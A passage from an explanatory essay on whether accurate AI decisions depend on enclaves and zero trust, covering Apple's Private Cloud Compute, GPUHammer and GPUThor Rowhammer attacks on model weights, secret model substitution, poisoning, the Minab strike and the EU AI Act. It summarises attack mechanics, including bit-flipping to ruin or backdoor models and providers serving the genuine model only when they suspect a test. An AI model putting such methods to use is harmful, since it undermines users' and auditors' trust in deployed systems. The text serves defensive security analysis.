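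Public code isn't enough if few skilled people check it. Miller found only one professional audit of the software these companies share, and no reward programme that covers them. Apple does pay researchers for important findings and provides tools for running PCC's software on a Mac, which should attract more researchers. But its compiled programs are harder to read than the public code in which Miller and the others missed flaws. Many OpenAI customers might also come to depend on such checks, since the company said in November that it was testing private inference.

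### A special server for one person

An attacker who has compromised one PCC server may want to route a particular patient's requests to it. The requests that reach Apple's load balancer don't identify the patient, so the attacker would also have to compromise the relay to pick them out by the patient's IP address.

The compromised server can still catch requests by chance. Suppose Apple has 10,000 servers and gives each phone a random set of 50. Only 0.5% of requests are readable by the compromised server. Over 200 independent requests, however, the chance that it could read at least one of the patient's is:

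1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The server would have to receive that request as well as be able to decrypt it, so the real chance is much lower unless the attacker also controls the load balancer. Such an attacker could also put the compromised server in every set, so Apple makes the load balancer's choices open to statistical auditing. Anonymity helps less with a discharge letter, because the patient's name is usually at the top.

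A malicious update could target one person without a special server. Every machine could run the same logged program, which would behave normally unless it found a certain name in the text. Random routing doesn't protect against this, so someone has to find the hidden instruction in the compiled code.

The phone is another weak point because it checks the server's software against the log, and Apple writes the phone's software. An update made for one patient's phone could skip the check and send letters to an unlisted server. PCC's log would not show the update because it covers only server software. Encrypted messaging has the same weakness, since a modified version of WhatsApp could copy messages before encrypting them.

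### A government order

If PCC works as described, a legal order for old conversations would produce almost nothing, because the servers have deleted them. To comply with an order to collect future ones, Apple would have to change its software. It could log a new version of the server software, which would leave a public record even if the order banned Apple from discussing it. It could also send one person a special phone update, which would be easier to hide.

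The move to Google's data centres means a government can also approach Google. InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who asks what happens if Google must comply with a request that wouldn't bind Apple. If the phone's checks work, Google can't replace PCC's software without failing them. But a government could still order Google to admit agents with an interposer, who would get queries from whichever users happened to reach the machine they attached it to. This would be a poor way to investigate one suspect, but an intelligence agency might want a random sample of users' queries.

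## Whether accurate AI decisions depend on protected computation

The NSA and its partner agencies call trusted environments essential wherever the accuracy of data directly affects an AI system's decisions. The case for that advice can be set out as an argument:

1. Testers measured the system's accuracy with a particular model, program and data pipeline.
2. If any of these changes while the system is in use, its decisions can become wrong without anyone noticing.
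3. Ordinary security controls don't exclude everyone who could make such a change.
4. Enclaves and zero trust prevent these changes or reveal them.
5. Therefore, AI decisions that must be accurate depend on enclaves and zero trust.

The third step holds for rented machines, because an administrator who controls the hypervisor can alter an ordinary virtual machine's memory regardless of the hospital's login rules. It is less obvious whether anyone would notice the change or whether an enclave would prevent it.

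### One flipped bit in an image classifier

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of memory repeatedly drains charge from neighbouring rows and can flip their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that an attacker could use Rowhammer to ruin another customer's AI model on a shared GPU. The attacker needs no special privileges, only time on the same GPU, which some cloud services share among customers in short time slices.

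1. The attacker tests its own memory until it finds a bit that flips.
2. It releases that piece of memory just before the victim loads a model. RAPIDS, a widely used memory manager, immediately gives released memory to the next program that asks, so one of the victim's weights ends up on the weak bit.
3. The attacker reads nearby rows rapidly until the bit flips. The memory chip has a defence that can track up to 16 heavily used rows at once, so the attacker uses more than 16.

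The damage depends on which bit flips. The models stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the number's scale), and ten for the fraction. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. Changing the last fraction bit turns 0.5 into only about 0.5005.

The table shows how often each of five image classifiers chose the right label before and after the top exponent bit of one weight was flipped.

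| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% |
| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% |

The test used 1,000 possible labels, so random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, and the damaged models did no better. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each flipping the bit in a different weight, but the average loss exceeded 99% after only eight attempts. Two other weak bits fell in the fraction and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

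The experiment gives strong evidence that a tiny change can make decisions wrong, but little evidence that the errors would go unnoticed. Doctors would probably notice on the first day if a triage service scored patients at random. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers flipped bits to plant backdoors. A hospital would find these much harder to detect because the model misbehaves only on inputs the attacker chooses.

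The attack flipped bits on the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out, but not on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on a laptop's RTX 3080. Error correction, which stores extra bits so that the memory can repair a single flipped bit, was off on all three. The team found that turning it on would stop the attack on the A6000 but slow AI programs by 3 to 10%.

### GPUThor and error correction

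NVIDIA told GPU owners worried about Rowhammer attacks to turn on error correction, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that error correction isn't enough to stop these attacks.

GPUs merge repeated reads of the same memory to save time, which had limited earlier attacks. The team spread the reads across separate groups of threads so that the GPU carried out each one. They also found that the memory's built-in defence acted only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so they timed their heaviest hammering to fall in between. With error correction off, they flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, and about 378,000 on an A5000. The A4000 and A4500 were also vulnerable.

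With that many flips, some land close together. Error correction on these GPUs is thought to work on blocks of 16 bytes. It repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but with three it may change the wrong bit and pass on bad data without warning. Across the four GPUs, the team found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three.

The researchers could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the cloud provider that rented them the other GPUs didn't offer the option. The attack then caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also found an error that went undetected, and used it to take control of the whole computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the takeover took less than two minutes. An attacker could also use detected errors, because the GPU kept using the corrupted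 data for about 10 milliseconds before stopping the program. That version of the takeover only worked if the hardware barrier between the GPU and main memory was turned off.

GPUThor demonstrated crashes and takeovers but did not demonstrate damage to models. However, an attacker who controls the computer can replace a model with a slightly worse one, and doctors could easily miss the change. The GPUThor attack flipped no bits on the other GPUs the team tried, including the A10, A30, L4, L40 and RTX 4090. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026.

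### Whether confidential mode would detect a flipped bit

NVIDIA's confidential mode isn't available on the four affected GPUs because it arrived with the later Hopper generation. On GPUs that have it, confidential mode would block the GPUHammer attack. Lin and colleagues note in the GPUHammer paper that the mode assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine, so another customer can't place data next to the model's weights. They left other Rowhammer attacks on such systems for future work. For instance, a malicious program inside the same virtual machine would still share the GPU with the model.

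If a bit flipped, neither of confidential mode's main checks would detect it. The GPU's report covers its firmware and settings, and the encrypted link protects the weights only on their way into the GPU. Error correction, a separate feature, might repair the flip. The GPUThor paper lists memory integrity protection, which detects altered data, as a possible remedy.

Encryption without integrity protection could even make a flip worse. If a model runs in processor memory encrypted with AES-XTS, one flipped bit in an encrypted block turns all 16 bytes into random data when the processor decrypts them. The block holds eight 16-bit weights. In a random 16-bit number, the top exponent bit is 1 half the time, which makes the weight at least 2 in size and often far larger, whereas trained weights are usually well below 1. The chance that at least one of the eight weights is affected is:

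1 − 0.5⁸ ≈ 99.6%

A customer who is worried about memory faults therefore needs error correction or integrity tags as well as encryption.

### Paying for one model and getting another

A provider can also change the model on purpose, quietly answering some requests with a smaller one to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and notes that it makes services built on the model less reliable and invalidates benchmarks run through the provider.

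The paper analyses several ways a provider can substitute a different model for the one it advertises. The provider can compress the advertised model by storing its weights with fewer bits, or send only a random share of requests to a cheaper model. To avoid detection, it can serve the advertised model when it suspects a test, or limit the information it returns so that customers have less to compare. Customers see only the answers, not the weights or the servers, so it is also hard to establish how common substitution is.

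Suppose the triage model that the doctors tested is right for 95% of patients and a cheaper one is right for 85%. If the provider sends a fifth of requests to the cheaper model, overall accuracy falls to:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%

A hospital that checked 200 cases would expect 14 errors instead of 10, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Over 10,000 patients, the substitution would cause 200 extra errors. This example supports the second step of the argument better than GPUHammer does, because the change is too small to stand out.

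Zero trust at the hospital wouldn't prevent the provider from changing the model, since the provider is entitled to change its own service. An enclave could prevent this if the hospital's policy requires the hash of the tested weights and the measured program loads nothing else. The policy would also have to specify the settings, such as the adapter strength in Li and colleagues' system.

### A faithful computation with a wrong result

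If attestation succeeds and the protection holds, the hospital can infer that the approved model processed the input it received. The answer can still be wrong if the model or the input is flawed, because an enclave doesn't check the accuracy of either.

An attacker who poisoned the training data, for example by labelling scans of collapsed lungs as healthy, would have done so before anyone computed the hash of the weights, so the poisoned model would always match its reference value. A poor model that nobody had tampered with would match too. If a hospital tests a good model on adults and then starts using it for children, it can become less accurate even though the model, program and pipeline have not changed.

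Protected computation also lets bad inputs through. One example is credit scoring, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, except for systems that detect financial fraud, as Leaseurope explains. Suppose a lender runs its scoring model in an enclave, and the credit bureau still lists an applicant's repaid loan as unpaid. Every security check succeeds because the bureau's signature on the record is valid and the enclave runs the approved model, but the lender refuses the applicant based on the outdated record.

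The hardware property called freshness doesn't catch the outdated record, because "unpaid" is the latest value anyone wrote. Zero trust can keep unauthorized people from editing the record, but the error came from a clerk who was authorized to update it and didn't. The lender needs a limit on how old a record may be and a way for applicants to correct mistakes.

### The strike on the school in Minab

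Outdated records may have had far worse consequences on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, when missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children.

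US databases had listed the compound as a military site for years. Satellite images suggest that builders had walled the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Military staff later entered the site into Maven, a targeting platform made by Palantir, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

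Press reports disagree about how far AI was to blame:

- Officials told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.
- Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who blame the people who compiled the target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school.
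- CNN's sources say the Pentagon's target-development platform did include alerts about old intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Even US responsibility for the strike is in dispute. President Trump blamed Iran in March, while US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried it out. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

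Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone tampered with a computer. Even in a flawless enclave, Maven would have processed the same outdated record and made the same recommendation. Stricter access control wouldn't have helped either, because more people needed to see the analyst's note. After the strike, Palantir addressed the problem more directly by adding features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies.

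### Other ways to catch a wrong result

A hospital has several other ways to protect the accuracy of its triage scores. The table compares how they would deal with four problems.

| Safeguard | A flipped bit ruins the model | The provider uses a cheaper model for some requests | The operator alters one patient's score | A patient's record is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested enclave | Keeps other customers off the GPU, but doesn't detect the flip | Prevents it, if the policy fixes the weights and settings | Prevents it, unless the hardware has a flaw | No help |
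| The hospital's own machines | Keep other customers off the GPU | Prevent it | Remove the outside operator | No help |
| A second run elsewhere | Detects it | Detects it where the answers differ | Detects it | No help |
| Test cases with known answers | Detect it quickly | Detect it after hundreds of cases | No help | No help |
| Review by a doctor | Detects it quickly | Unlikely to detect it | May detect it | Helps if the doctor has newer information |

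A hospital that runs the model on its own servers is the clearest counterexample to the conclusion that accurate decisions depend on enclaves, because it has no cloud operator to exclude. It still has to control its own administrators and keep intruders out, so zero trust remains useful. It also needs money, space, skilled staff and a model company willing to hand over its weights.

A second run works if different people control the two machines. The same model can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the hospital should compare the final triage category rather than every digit. Running the model twice doubles the computing cost and lets two operators see the patient's notes. It also can't detect an error that both copies share, such as one caused by a poisoned model.

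Test cases are easy to run and detect severe damage very well. Given ten pictures, an intact ResNet50 should label about eight correctly, while the damaged one would probably get them all wrong. The hospital would need about 800 cases with known answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 93%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Fingerprinting the model may be more efficient than measuring its accuracy. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests fingerprinting on relays, services that pass customers' requests on to a model company. An auditor records how the genuine model responds, then checks whether the relay's answers are consistent with that record. The evaluation covered 16 models from ten families, and included relays that replaced every answer and relays that replaced only some. In the second case, the auditor also estimated the share of answers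 replaced. The test needs no special hardware, but a provider that recognises the auditor's questions can send those to the genuine model. The test also can't show what happened to a particular patient's request.

Human review can catch errors that no computer check would if the reviewer has time and a separate source of information. A doctor who examines the patient may realise that a "routine" score is wrong, but she has little reason to object if she sees only the score and the record that produced it. In Minab, nobody from the military's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the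 answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

### Linking a test score to the model in service

Enclaves have one advantage over these safeguards: they can connect a published test result to the model answering requests. Normally, an auditor tests one copy of a model, the company runs another, and customers have to trust that the two are the same.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks inside enclaves, so that auditors and users can verify the results without exposing a company's model or the test data. Applied to the triage service, the process could work like this:

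1. The model company and an auditor check the same enclave. The company sends it the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends encrypted patient cases with known answers.
2. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, test program and cases.
3. When the hospital later connects to the live service, it checks that the service's enclave has loaded weights with the same hash.

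The hospital would then have evidence that the model reading its patients' notes is the one that scored 95%. Keeping the cases secret also makes it harder for the company to train the model on them. Without an enclave, the company could still publish the hash of the audited weights, but the hospital couldn't confirm that the live service was using them.

The link covers only what the statement lists. If the statement omits the model's instructions or the number of bits per weight, the company could change either and keep the same hash. The test cases also have to resemble the hospital's own patients. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on hardware makers. A forged report like DDRop's could attach a good score to the wrong model.

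### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their working lives. Their instructions must state how accurate they are. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.

Article 15 doesn't mention enclaves, attestation or zero trust, and requires only technical measures that suit the circumstances and risks. A company could therefore use an enclave to help meet its duty, or run the system on its own well-guarded machines. An enclave alone wouldn't be enough, because the attacks the article lists include poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model.

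A cloud administrator who changed a triage score would be an unauthorised third party. A company that secretly replaced its own model probably wouldn't count as one, but it could still breach the duty to keep accuracy consistent. The accuracy figure in its instructions would also no longer be true.

These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and emergency patient triage. Pinsent Masons reports that the provisional agreement set a date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. That later date may apply to triage software sold as part of a medical device.

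### The strongest version of the claim

A triage score is right or wrong regardless of the hardware that produced it, and an unprotected server can return correct scores for years. An enclave gives the hospital a reason to believe that the tested model produced the score. Protected computation therefore affects how confident the hospital can be in the scores, and how much it matters depends on who runs the machine and how easily the hospital can check the scores.

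A hospital can do without an enclave if it owns the machine or if a doctor can quickly verify each result. The case for an enclave is much stronger if the hospital has to use a machine run by someone it doesn't trust and can't check every answer. It then needs evidence the operator can't forge. A second operator could provide such evidence by repeating the computation, but would also see the notes. Cryptographic methods could provide it without relying on a chipmaker, but they are still too slow for a large model in a busy emergency department.

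The argument therefore depends largely on the need for secrecy. When the notes must stay private and the result must come from the tested model, an attested enclave is the only practical option for a large model on an untrusted machine. Hospitals that pool their records are in this position even if one of them owns the server, because the others would otherwise have to trust the owner. They also need zero trust, or something equally strict, to control who can change the records and the list of approved models before either reaches the enclave.

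The claim that accurate AI decisions depend on protected computation holds only in a narrower form. When an AI decision is computed from secret data on a machine that the people relying on it neither control nor trust, they currently need an attested enclave to be confident that the tested system made the decision. Attacks such as StackWarp and DDRop limit even that confidence, because they let an attacker interfere with a computation while the launch measurement still looks correct.
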